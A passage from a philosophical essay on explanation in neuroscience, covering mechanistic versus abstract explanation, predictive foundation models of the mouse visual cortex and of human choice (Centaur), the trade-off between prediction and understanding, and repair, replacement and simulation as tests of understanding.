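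The adder supports the view that explaining a system means describing its organised parts. The argument about the carry wire depends on the circuit working column by column, since a machine that looked up every sum in a stored table would have no carry wire. The five-gate limit depends on the gates having two inputs. These explanations leave out what the parts are made of but keep their number, their functions and how they are connected. Someone who holds this view can therefore accept everything an engineer says about adders.

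Even the material is irrelevant only within limits. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) points out that the voltages in a chip always vary continuously, and that logic describes them well only while the clock is slow enough for them to settle. A chip's designers know the safe speed and can explain why small differences in voltage do not matter below it. Batterman asks for this sort of reason, and nobody could give one for the claim that a brain might as well be made of Swiss cheese.

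Different kinds of adder all meet the requirements of addition. Those requirements explain the 6502's adder partly because its engineers had them in mind when they designed it. A neuroscientist who says that a circuit divides because division is efficient has no designer who can confirm that reason.

### Which details belong in an explanation

Critics of mechanists often assume that mechanists want as much detail as possible. Kaplan gave them some grounds for this by holding that relevant details improve an explanation. But Craver, as Baumgartner and Casini quote him, had asked in 2007 for "all and only" the relevant components and features, which rules out irrelevant ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he denies being committed to the view that more details are always better.

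Craver and Kaplan set out their position more exactly in 2020. They hold that we always explain why one thing happened *rather than* another, and that a detail is relevant only if it makes a difference to that contrast. They consider an explanation complete if it includes all the details that make such a difference and no others.

The adder shows that which details belong in an explanation depends on the contrast in the question. The chip gave 4 rather than 2 for 3 + 1 because the carry wire between the first two columns went high and the next column used the carry. The wire's exact voltage is irrelevant here, and mentioning it would make the explanation worse. But the rule for carrying is not enough to explain why the answer was ready after 60 billionths of a second rather than 50, because the timing also depends on the voltages and the electrical resistance of the wires.

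This removes part of the conflict with Ross. Craver and Kaplan's view agrees with hers that an explanation of why class I neurons start firing gradually rather than abruptly should leave out the channels that make no difference to the bifurcation. They still disagree with her about whether an equation with no components in it can be the explanation.

An explanation can also leave out too much. In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) observes that people prefer explanations that are fairly abstract but not extremely so. He argues that Woodward's account of explanation predicts this preference, because the purpose of explaining is to identify changes that would have made a difference. "The carry wire was at 4.7 volts" is too specific, since it suggests that 4.6 volts might have given another answer. "The chip was in one of the states that lead to a 4" is too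 abstract, because it doesn't show what to change. "The carry wire was high" avoids both problems.

Neither proposal settles how many levels down an explanation should go. The carry depends on gates, the gates on transistors, and the transistors on the movement of electrons in silicon. Electrons therefore affect whether the wire goes high. To leave them out, Craver and Kaplan need to show that the electrons make no further difference once we know what the gates did.

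### A mapping that allows for abstraction

In *3M++*, Cao and Yamins keep the 3M requirement but change what in the model has to correspond to what in the brain. They are mainly interested in artificial neural networks as models of the *ventral visual pathway*, a series of brain areas that people and monkeys use to recognise objects. The units in these networks have firing rates but no spikes, ion channels or chemistry. Cao and Yamins reply that experimenters leave out the same things when they record only how often a neuron fires.

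They require a model to be *runnable* so that it doesn't leave out too much. It must take the same kind of input as the real system and produce the behaviour in question, including for new inputs. A diagram with one box for each visual area might be correct, but it can't take a photograph and return the name of an object. A runnable model may omit ion channels if it can do the task without them.

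They also set a standard for how closely the model has to match. In the later visual areas, no neuron in one monkey has an exact counterpart in another. Researchers can try instead to predict a neuron in one animal from a weighted sum of many neurons in the other. Here is a simplified example with two neurons from monkey S and one from monkey T:

| Picture | First neuron in S | Second neuron in S | Neuron in T |
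|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| House | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Car | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The neuron in T always fires at half the first rate plus half the second. If weights like these also work for new pictures, the two animals are alike in the relevant sense. Cao and Yamins propose comparing a model with a monkey in the same way that researchers have to compare one monkey with another. Weighted sums are their current best guess for the later areas, though no experiment had recorded enough neurons to confirm it. For the primary visual cortex, they expect something closer to a neuron-to-neuron match.

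They apply the criteria to several models:

| Model | Does it meet 3M++? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor model of the primary visual cortex | Yes, as far as its predictions are accurate | It runs on any image, and each filter corresponds to a cell |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with its variables read as parts of ion channels | Yes | Its variables correspond to real parts |
| Network that predicts a protein's shape from its genetic sequence | No | Its layers correspond to nothing that builds or folds the protein |
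| Seven-layer network trained to imitate one neuron of the cortex | No | It predicts the neuron's output well, but its layers correspond to no parts of the cell |

They also reject a network with a single enormous layer, even if it performs the same task as one with many layers. Researchers would need a different kind of mapping to match this network to a brain with several visual areas than to match one monkey's brain to another's.

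We can test this standard on the adder. Suppose an engineer turns the adder's table into a network with 131,072 units, one for each row, and each unit is active only when its own input arrives. The value of every wire in a real adder then equals a weighted sum of these units, with a weight of 1 for each row in which the wire is high and 0 for the rest. By this measure, the table would match both a chip that passes the carry from bit to bit and one that works out the carries together, even though the table has no carries.

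Cao and Yamins can exclude the table. Two 6502 chips correspond wire for wire, so under their rule a model of the chip must correspond to it wire for wire too. They also say that the mapping should be reversible, and weighted sums of the adder's few wires could not reproduce all the rows of the table. But their formula for comparing a model with a monkey maps only from the model's units to the monkey's neurons. Testing it on new pictures gives some protection, because a unit that responds to only one picture does not help predict the response to another. The test would be stricter if researchers also tried to predict the model's units from the monkey's neurons.

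### Words and models

On Kaplan's reasoning, the Gabor model is a summary. Chirimuuta holds that it explains without describing a mechanism, while Cao and Yamins count it as a description of a mechanism. All of them know that it fits many cells fairly well and leaves out the synapses. Chirimuuta disagrees with Cao and Yamins mainly about what "mechanism" means, which no finding about the visual cortex could settle. The model describes a mechanism if a mechanism can consist of cells and the operations they perform on signals, but not if the description has to include the physical means by which cells perform them.

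The dispute over Ross's canonical model is about whether to accept an explanation without components, not just about how to use the word "explanation". Allowing more abstraction would not make θ and r components. The reduction gives a good reason to accept the explanation anyway, because it shows which differences between neurons do not matter and why. There is no such argument for the seven-layer imitation of a neuron. Ross would not accept the imitation as an explanation on its predictions alone, since she thinks earlier defenders of mathematical models in neuroscience were wrong to cite predictive success without saying in what other sense the models explain.

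There is also a real disagreement about efficiency. Someone who accepts that neurons divide because division suits natural images will want to know about the statistics of those images, and whether evolution or learning could have found the code. Craver and Kaplan would regard the work as unfinished until someone had identified the cells or synapses that do the dividing. The two research programmes can fail separately. The discovery of a new kind of synapse could overturn the explanation based on cells and synapses but leave the one based on efficiency intact, while better measurements of natural images could do the opposite.

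## Does accurate prediction of brain activity or behaviour give understanding?

The seven-layer imitation of a neuron is a small example of a method that researchers now apply to whole brain areas and to human behaviour. They train a flexible model on recordings, without deciding in advance what it should compute, and judge it by how well it predicts.

### How researchers fit and score a predictive model

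To build a model of vision in this way, researchers show an animal videos, record how its neurons respond, and set some of the recordings aside. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions of them, until its outputs are close to the other recordings. The researchers then run the model on the videos that produced the set-aside recordings and compare its outputs with those recordings.

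Models need to be tested on held-out data because a model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce its training data without capturing any pattern in them. Suppose an engineer copies 100,000 of the 131,072 rows of an adder's input-output table. The copy gives no answer for the other 31,072 rows, whereas a network that has learned to add gets them right. Testing on held-out data therefore exposes memorisation, but it does not reveal how a system adds, because different kinds of adder give the same answers to the held-out sums.

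Neurons also respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same video, so even a perfect model could not match the recordings exactly. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation any model could reach and divide their own model's correlation by it. If the limit is 0.6 and the model reaches 0.45, its normalised score is 0.75.

A model of human choices gives each option a probability. Its score for one choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person picked, and researchers average this over all the choices. Lower scores are better:

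| Probability given to the actual choice | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |

### A model of the mouse's visual cortex

Two models of this kind appeared in *Nature* in 2025. For one of them, Wang, Fahey and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025). Each mouse watched videos with its head held still but could walk on a treadmill.

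The model is an artificial neural network with four parts. One uses the direction of the mouse's gaze to compute how the screen looks to the mouse. Another turns the mouse's running speed and pupil size into signals about its state. The *core*, the largest part, combines these outputs into a set of visual features. The *readout* then predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the features at one place in the visual field.

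Wang and colleagues trained a single core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. They then kept the core fixed and fitted only the other three parts to new mice. For comparison, they trained complete models from scratch on each new mouse.

| Test on new mice | Training video needed with the shared core | Training video needed from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Natural videos: median score above 0.65 in every mouse | Under 30 minutes | Over 60 minutes |
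| Drifting striped patches: median score above 0.55 | 16 minutes | Over 60 minutes |

The striped patches are the harder test, because the researchers had trained every part of the model on natural videos alone. The model also predicted responses to flashing dots, moving dots and noise patterns. Tuning curves measured in the model agreed well with those measured in the mice. For the 11% of neurons most selective for the angle of an edge, the preferred angle in the model typically differed from the real one by 4 degrees. Researchers can therefore use the model to answer many what-if questions about what the mouse sees.

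The model's readout weights, 512 for each neuron, also held information about anatomy. One mouse came from the MICrONS project, in which researchers recorded its neurons and then mapped the same piece of cortex with an electron microscope. Using only the weights, Wang and colleagues predicted which of 11 anatomical types a neuron belonged to and were right 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. They also checked that the weights added information beyond a neuron's depth, because types differ in depth and recordings get noisier with depth.

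This is impressive, since nobody had given the model any anatomy. But it shows that cells of different shapes respond differently, not how their shapes and connections produce the responses. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, likewise conclude that such correspondences do not reveal the circuit mechanisms by which the cortex computes. The readouts for all the visual areas draw on the same core, and no path in the model runs from one area to the next, so the model can't be used to predict the effect of cutting the fibres between two areas.

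### Centaur

The other model, Centaur, predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as English text. They then added 0.15% more parameters to Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained the new parameters to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions or the results.

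They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tried it on experiments that were not in the training data:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
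| Questions based on a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the training experiments. A model would score 0.44 by giving the actual choice a probability of 64% every time, and 0.56 by giving it 57%, so Centaur's advantage per choice is moderate. Its result in the last row is less impressive. Law school admission questions usually have five options, and a model that gave each option the same probability would score 1.61. If these questions also had five options, Centaur did no better than that.

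Binz and colleagues call for researchers to translate Centaur into a unified theory of human cognition, and do not present it as a finished theory.

### Can Centaur behave like a participant?

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than choosing as a person would. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left one pays out more often for the first 50 trials, and the right one does after that. The person picks the left machine 55 times, notices the change, and picks the right one for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is correct in 98 of its 99 predictions. If the same model played by itself, it would repeat its own first choice on every trial and never switch to the other machine.

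*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used this contrast to test Centaur. On a task with a switch like this one, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did. When each model played by itself, however, Centaur adapted only weakly after the switch, and in some runs not at all, while Llama adapted more. The choices the models predicted came from a simple learning model, not from people, which weakens the test.

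In their second task, which tests exploration, people try the less familiar machine more often when they have many choices left in which to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not show this effect when it played by itself. Binz and colleagues had reported that, on the same task, Centaur explored about as much as people and earned about as many points (54.1 on average, against 52.8 for people). The teams measured exploration differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Average earnings can also match even if the pattern of choices does not.

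The last task was a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people, and a model designed for the task predicted and imitated people's behaviour better than Centaur did.

It is also unclear what Centaur should be compared with. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises Binz and colleagues for leaving out models built on *cognitive architectures*, general theories of how memory, attention and reasoning work together. It points out that these models give detailed accounts of the steps behind many complex tasks. Even for simple tasks, a good standard can be hard to find. In one task that Binz and colleagues used, the chance of a reward keeps changing and no choice is simply correct. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) therefore uses a learning model fitted to other people's choices as the nearest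 thing to a human baseline.

### Prediction without the task

If Centaur can predict choices without information about the task, its success may have little to do with how people perform the task. In 2025 Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy in some experiments when they gave it only a participant's earlier choices. Serre and Pavlick consider relying only on earlier choices incompatible with human decision-making, since people look at the options before they choose.

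Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this on a larger scale. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data, and for eight of them removed different kinds of information in 27 experiments. For each version they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

(score for guessing − score with the altered text) / (score for guessing − score with the full text)

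With two options, guessing scores 0.69. If a model scores 0.40 with the full text and 0.45 without the instructions, it keeps 0.24/0.29, or about 83%, of its advantage. Their averages were:

| What the model received | Share of the advantage that remained |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The usual layout, with vague phrases in place of the stimuli and results, and minimal instructions | −0.12 |
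| Earlier choices and minimal instructions | −0.26 |

The models therefore hardly needed the instructions but relied heavily on what participants saw and what happened after each choice. Oh and Gobet confirmed that earlier choices are enough for prediction in the two tasks Xie and Zhu had examined, which have a strong sequential pattern, but found that they are not enough in general. Negative values mean that the models did worse than guessing, so some of the drop in performance may come from confusion over unfamiliar text and not just from missing information. Still, it is hard to argue that models of this kind generally ignore the task.

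Oh and Gobet also found that model size made little difference on experiments within the training range. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. On 18 new experiments, the models differed much more, and only three of the 14 models beat the best language model not trained on human choices. Accuracy on familiar experiments was therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on new ones.

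They conclude that these models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". In their view, the models are useful for estimating how predictable people are in an experiment, and so how much a theory has left to account for. This is a modest use, but psychologists can't easily get that estimate another way. If a theory predicts 65% of choices, psychologists need to know whether the rest are random or the theory has missed something.

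### A network that predicts orbits

Researchers can't check whether Centaur has found the processes behind human choices, because nobody knows what those processes are. They can make such a check on planets. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and could predict their positions accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ of the planet and the sun and on the distance r between them:

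F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its outputs.

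The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When Vafa and colleagues gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search recovered Newton's law, so the search program did not cause the wrong formulas.

These formulas describe what the network produced after extra training on forces, not how it predicted positions. It might have predicted them by some other consistent method. But the experiment does show that learning to predict orbits almost perfectly did not prepare the network to learn Newton's force from a few examples.

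Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the reason. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own symbol. The network started with no information about which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added small errors to the positions during training so that the network would learn to correct its own mistakes. They then varied how many past positions it could use, and measured how closely a weighted sum of its internal signals could match the force or the shape of the orbit, with 1 as a perfect match:

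| | 2 positions | 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Measurements of the ellipse | About 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Errors in long-range predictions | Larger | Smaller |

Two positions are enough if one knows the force. For a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet orbits the sun in a circle of radius 1, in units that make its acceleration 1, and its position is given at time steps of 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it kept moving in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has to compute something like this pull. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve, which is less sensitive to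 small errors.

The network that predicted better had learned Kepler's ellipses, while the one that predicted worse had learned Newton's force. Choosing by accuracy alone would have meant picking the network that can't be used to explain why the orbits are ellipses. The second network's success is also narrower than Newton's, because all the planets in the simulation circled a sun of the same mass, so the network did not have to learn how the force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues found the force because they knew what to look for, which researchers studying a brain do not.

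Neither experiment is evidence that AI systems in general can only predict. Both tested networks trained to continue sequences of positions, and Liu and colleagues got a different result by making a few simple changes to the training.

### Chirimuuta's trade-off

The orbit networks show that a more accurate model can explain less. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that something similar is now usual in parts of neuroscience. Her main example is a device that records signals from the motor cortex, the area that controls movement, and uses them to move a cursor or a robotic arm.

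The program in the device has to work out the intended movement from the firing of many neurons. An early method, from 1986, assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires less the further the movement departs from it. For each neuron, the program draws an arrow in the preferred direction, with a length proportional to the firing rate, and then adds up the arrows. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires 40 times a second and one that prefers "left" fires 10 times, the predicted movement is downwards and about 14 degrees to the left. The method also assumes that preferred directions are spread evenly, which is false, but it worked surprisingly well.

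A later method, the Kalman filter, combines the neurons' signals with a prediction of where the cursor is heading, which makes the cursor's movement smoother. In 2012 David Sussillo and colleagues used an artificial neural network with feedback loops instead, and the cursor reached its targets faster. But the network's builders can't say how a change in firing rate will affect the movement without running the network.

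Chirimuuta finds the same trend in vision. Early models of cells in the retina and visual cortex added up the light in different parts of the receptive field. They were easy to understand but failed to predict cells' responses to natural scenes. In 2016 Lane McIntosh and colleagues trained a network on the retina's responses to flickering noise, and it predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well.

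Chirimuuta holds that a model gives understanding only if it is intelligible, meaning that scientists can tell roughly what it will do without calculating. In her view, the older models were intelligible because scientists could draw them as circuits, they rested on stated assumptions about what neurons do, they were mostly simple sums, and their equations were known. The new networks have none of these features. Even if somebody extracted a network's equation, she expects it would have too many terms for anyone to see at a glance what changing one would do.

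The networks might count as a success under Hempel and Oppenheim's covering-law account, since they show which response to expect. Chirimuuta objects that they do not help explain why neurons compute this function and not another. The older models do help, because scientists can ask whether adding or dividing signals in that way would be efficient.

She expects accuracy and understanding to conflict where a system is complex, simple equations fit it badly, and scientists want to predict its behaviour in natural conditions as well as in the laboratory. She does not claim that they conflict everywhere in science.

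### Does understanding have to rest on truth?

Chirimuuta adopts a *non-factive* account, on which understanding does not require true or even approximately true explanations. This is in reply to the objection that the older models, because they are false, cannot provide more understanding than models that come closer to the truth. A model that copied every feature of the brain would be as hard to comprehend as the brain itself, so scientists have to simplify and distort to make a model people can use.

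Engineers treat every voltage on a chip as exactly high or exactly low. This is false, but it makes the chip much easier to understand. The simplification helps because the logical relations between the voltages are real, and because engineers know when it fails. Similarly, the arrows in the motor cortex model are useful partly because many neurons fire more for some directions of movement than for others. These cases show that a model can give understanding even when a good deal of it is false, but not that it can do so without being partly true. If firing had nothing to do with movement, a model that linked the two would be just as easy to grasp, but it would give only an illusion of understanding.

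### Crook and Kästner's reply

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that accurate models are often harder to understand, but deny that using them makes scientists understand the brain less. They think Chirimuuta confuses understanding a model with understanding the phenomenon it models.

They imagine Bob and Alice, who both want to predict something that depends on five factors. Bob uses a simple model that adds the first two, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model includes all five with different weights. She can't keep all of it in her head, so she leaves out the last factor. To put numbers on this, suppose the true value is:

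0.8f₁ + 0.9f₂ + 0.7f₃ + 0.2f₄ + 0.1f₅

If the factors are 1, 2, 5, 5 and 1, the true value is 7.2. Bob predicts 3 and Alice predicts 7.1. Alice understands her model less well than Bob understands his, but she understands the phenomenon better.

The example shows that a simpler model does not always give more understanding. But Alice knows what each term stands for and roughly how much it matters, which is what Chirimuuta says scientists lack when they use a trained network. If Alice had only a machine that printed 7.2, she would predict even better but would not understand the factors. Crook and Kästner recognise this problem and distinguish two obstacles. A trained network does not come with an explanation, and any explanation extracted from it may be complicated. They think that scientists can overcome the first obstacle by studying the network, and that the second makes understanding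 difficult but not impossible. They say it is an empirical question whether this will give a deeper understanding of the brain.

They also point out that scientists rarely rely on a single model. One of their examples is a study by Leo Kozachkov and colleagues on working memory, which holds information for a short time. Some neuroscientists think that brief changes in the strength of synapses help store this information. Kozachkov and colleagues trained some networks with such changes and some without. Both kinds could remember despite distractions, but those with the changes worked better after losing connections, and their activity was more like that of a monkey's prefrontal cortex.

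The study by Kozachkov and colleagues is a good example of a complex network helping scientists to understand something. It does not refute Chirimuuta, because her argument is about networks that researchers fit to recordings without any hypothesis. Kozachkov and colleagues had a hypothesis about synapses, and learned by comparing two kinds of network that they had built to differ in their synapses.

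### Prediction as an aim in its own right

Some researchers think their colleagues undervalue prediction. Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017) that psychologists have produced many intricate theories of mental mechanisms with little or unknown ability to predict behaviour. One cause is that psychologists often judge a theory by how well it fits the data they used to develop it. For example, a formula with 20 adjustable numbers can fit the test results of 20 people perfectly even if its inputs are random, but it would fail to predict the results of another 20 people. Yarkoni and Westfall recommended machine learning methods, including tests on held-out data, and thought that more attention to prediction would eventually improve understanding too.

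This criticism applies to explanations as well as predictive models. A mechanistic account that nobody has tested on new data may be only a how-possibly model, however satisfying it is.

In *The Predictive Turn in Neuroscience* (2022), Daniel Weiskopf regards predictive models as technological devices that help people make decisions, and holds that they have their own norms. In his view, whether such a model is good enough depends on the question it is meant to answer and the social setting in which people will use it.

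A network may be the most accurate of the motor cortex programs, but Chirimuuta notes that it needs a lot of computing power, while patients need a small, portable device. The Kalman filter may therefore be the better model for a patient, for practical reasons unrelated to truth or explanation. Neither program is meant to explain the motor cortex, so it would be a mistake to criticise either for failing to do so.

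Topological models represent the brain as a network of connected points and describe its overall pattern of connections. Researchers have used them to predict diseases and the outcomes of treatments. In *Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience* (2021), Bryce Gessell and colleagues argue that such predictions can guide interventions whether or not anyone knows the mechanism behind them.

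Accurate prediction is enough for many clinical decisions. If a model uses patterns of brain connections to predict reliably which patients will respond to a drug, a doctor can use it to decide whom to treat. But the pattern of connections may be a sign of the disease rather than a cause, so the doctor can't assume that changing it would cure the disease. To design a new treatment, researchers need to know which predictors of an illness also help to cause it.

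### From prediction to mechanism

A predictive model can also help people find an explanation that it does not contain. Binz and colleagues tried this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a description of how people chose. According to this description, people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties.

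Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices better than the three rules the original researchers had considered. But Centaur fitted them better still, scoring 72.5 to the rule's 181.7 on a measure where lower is better. So Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert favoured it.

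They therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average of two strategies, one that counts all experts equally and one that gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from most to least reliable. Suppose the best expert likes product A and the two least reliable experts like product B. A scores 1 under both strategies, while B scores 2 with equal weights and 0.375 with unequal weights. If people give 70% of the weight to the second strategy, B's combined score is about 0.86, so they will tend to choose A. The new formula is easy to read and scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

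Centaur showed where the rule failed. The improved formula is still a hypothesis about how people choose, because other processes could lead to the same choices. But unlike Centaur, it describes steps that psychologists can look for.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) automates more of this work. AI agents design experiments, Centaur simulates 25 participants in each one, and the agents build theories from its choices. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and found that they can also apply to people. The theories could still reproduce Centaur's mistakes, so the tests on people are essential.

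Serre and Pavlick want researchers to look inside the predictive models as well. They compare today's models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions accurately with a false system of circles upon circles. They suggest identifying the computations inside a network, connecting them to theories in neuroscience and psychology, and designing experiments to test the connection. They also suggest training networks under constraints like those of evolution and development, since there is little reason to expect a network that is free to solve a task in any way to solve it as a brain does.

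In one of their examples, researchers can make a language model that is processing the word "good" produce "bad" by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. A different pattern makes it produce the Spanish "bueno". The same patterns work for other words. If the brain organises meanings in a similar way, the difference between its activity for "good" and "bad" should resemble the difference for "hot" and "cold". Neuroscientists can test this with brain recordings. If the differences don't match, this idea about the brain is wrong, however well the language model predicts brain activity.

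## Is it enough to simulate, repair or replace a system?

Scientists and engineers have also proposed practical tests of understanding, such as whether a person can repair a system, replace one of its parts, build it or simulate it.

### Repairing a system

Jonas and Kording take Lazebnik's essay about the broken radio to mean that people understand a system once they can fix it. But a technician can fix a radio without understanding it. If one of its hundred components is dead, she can replace them one at a time with parts from a working radio of the same model until she hears music. Doctors also sometimes treat an illness without knowing how the treatment works. In 1949 the psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania. Psychiatrists still prescribe it for bipolar disorder but do not agree on how it works.

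People can also understand a system that they cannot repair. Suppose a 6502 gives 0 for 1 + 1 and 2 for 3 + 1, but correctly gives 3 for 2 + 1 and 4 for 2 + 2. An engineer can infer that the carry from the ones column is lost, because only the sums that produce this carry are wrong, and each is too small by 2. But she cannot repair the broken wire, which is less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide, so she will throw the chip away.

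Diagnosis is therefore a better test than repair. The engineer's inference depends on how an adder works, while the technician's method would work on almost any machine with spare parts. Someone could still diagnose faults from a memorised list of symptoms, but the list wouldn't help with an unrecorded fault.

### Replacing a part

Jonas and Kording mention a stricter criterion, by which people would understand a brain region if they could describe its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other accurately enough for a synthetic part to replace it. In *How Brains Are Built*, the neuroscientist Richard Granger (2017) gives artificial kidneys as a model. They use circuits and tiny fluid channels instead of living tissue, but do the same job well enough to keep patients alive. He also cites hearing implants, which more than 100,000 people had received.

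A hearing implant stimulates the auditory nerve through at most about two dozen electrodes, while a healthy ear has roughly 3,500 hair cells that pass sound to the nerve. Speech often sounds strange to new users, who get better at following it over several months. So the implant works partly because the brain adapts to it, whereas a 6502 microprocessor would not adapt to an adder that sent it slightly wrong digits.

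Someone can replace part of a system perfectly without knowing how the original works. An engineer could replace the 6502's adder with a memory chip that stores the adder's output for every possible input. The table would have 131,072 rows of nine binary digits, eight for the sum and one for the carry, or about 1.2 million digits in all. To fill it, she could feed every input to a working adder and record the outputs, which would take 0.13 seconds at a million rows per second. The 6502 would then run every program as before. She would know the adder's output for every input but not how the adder produces it, and she would not even need to recognise the operation as addition.

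In other cases, people can explain how a system works but can't build an adequate replacement. Physiologists know in detail how the heart pumps blood, yet surgeons mostly use artificial hearts to keep patients alive until a transplant, because the devices can cause blood clots and need an outside power supply.

### Building a system

Granger begins with a saying he attributes to the physicist Richard Feynman: "If I cannot build it, I do not understand it." By this standard, Granger writes, we understand "almost nothing about biology". But astronomers understand eclipses very well and cannot build a moon, so building can't be necessary for understanding.

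Some researchers make the opposite claim, that building a system is sufficient for understanding it. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), notes that defenders of artificial networks as models of the brain might define understanding as "being able to build". The 6502 is a counterexample to this too. Its manufacturer printed the circuits onto silicon through stencils called masks, and a factory that has the masks can make working chips even if nobody there understands the circuits.

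Building a system is more informative when the builders work from an explanation. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI examined a group of units that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network trained to classify pictures. They inferred an algorithm from the connections between the units, then implemented it from scratch in a new network. If their account had left out something essential, the new network would have failed to detect curves. Its success does not prove that the original works in the same way, because a different algorithm might also detect curves. To show that the original uses the algorithm they inferred, they had to compare their account with the original's connections.

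### Running the 6502 on paper

Granger also writes that when we fully understand a phenomenon, we can simulate it "with all its internal mechanisms intact". However, being able to simulate a system does not mean that we understand it. The Visual6502 simulation reproduces the chip's games exactly, but nobody learns what an adder is by running it.

The simulator stores the netlist and whether each wire is high or low. When a wire changes, the program finds the transistors that this wire controls and works out which other wires they now connect. If a group of connected wires includes ground, the program makes the whole group low. If not, and something connects the group to the high voltage, it makes the group high. It repeats this until nothing changes, and then advances the clock. The program applies the same few rules everywhere and doesn't mark some transistors as an adder and others as a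 register.

A clerk could follow these rules on paper and work out the right voltage on every wire for 3 + 1 without finding out that the chip had added two numbers. Conversely, the chip's designers understood it in 1975, decades before anyone simulated it transistor by transistor.

The simulation is still valuable. It produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data for every second of the chip's operation, and all of Jonas and Kording's experiments on the running chip depended on it. But their understanding of the chip had to come from elsewhere.

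### From a wiring diagram to a simulated fly

A *connectome*, a complete map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections, is the closest equivalent to a netlist for a brain. Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip from its netlist because they also knew the rule that every transistor follows. A connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how each neuron responds.

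Researchers usually estimate these missing numbers from recordings of activity. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out that many different sets of values can produce the same activity, and that more recordings alone will not show which set is right. They propose training a program to infer the numbers from images that show the molecules at each synapse. To train it, researchers would need both images and measurements of electrical responses from the same pieces of tissue, and no large collection of such data exists yet.

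In the meantime, modellers make simple assumptions. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of an adult fruit fly's brain, based on a connectome called FlyWire, in which every neuron follows the same two equations:

dv/dt = (v₀ − v + g) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Time is in milliseconds, v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 mV, and g is the input it has recently received. For each synapse between two neurons, a spike from the sending neuron raises the receiving neuron's g by 0.275 mV if the sender is excitatory and lowers it by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory. If v rises above −45 mV, the neuron sends a spike, returns to its resting voltage and does not respond to its inputs for 2.2 milliseconds.

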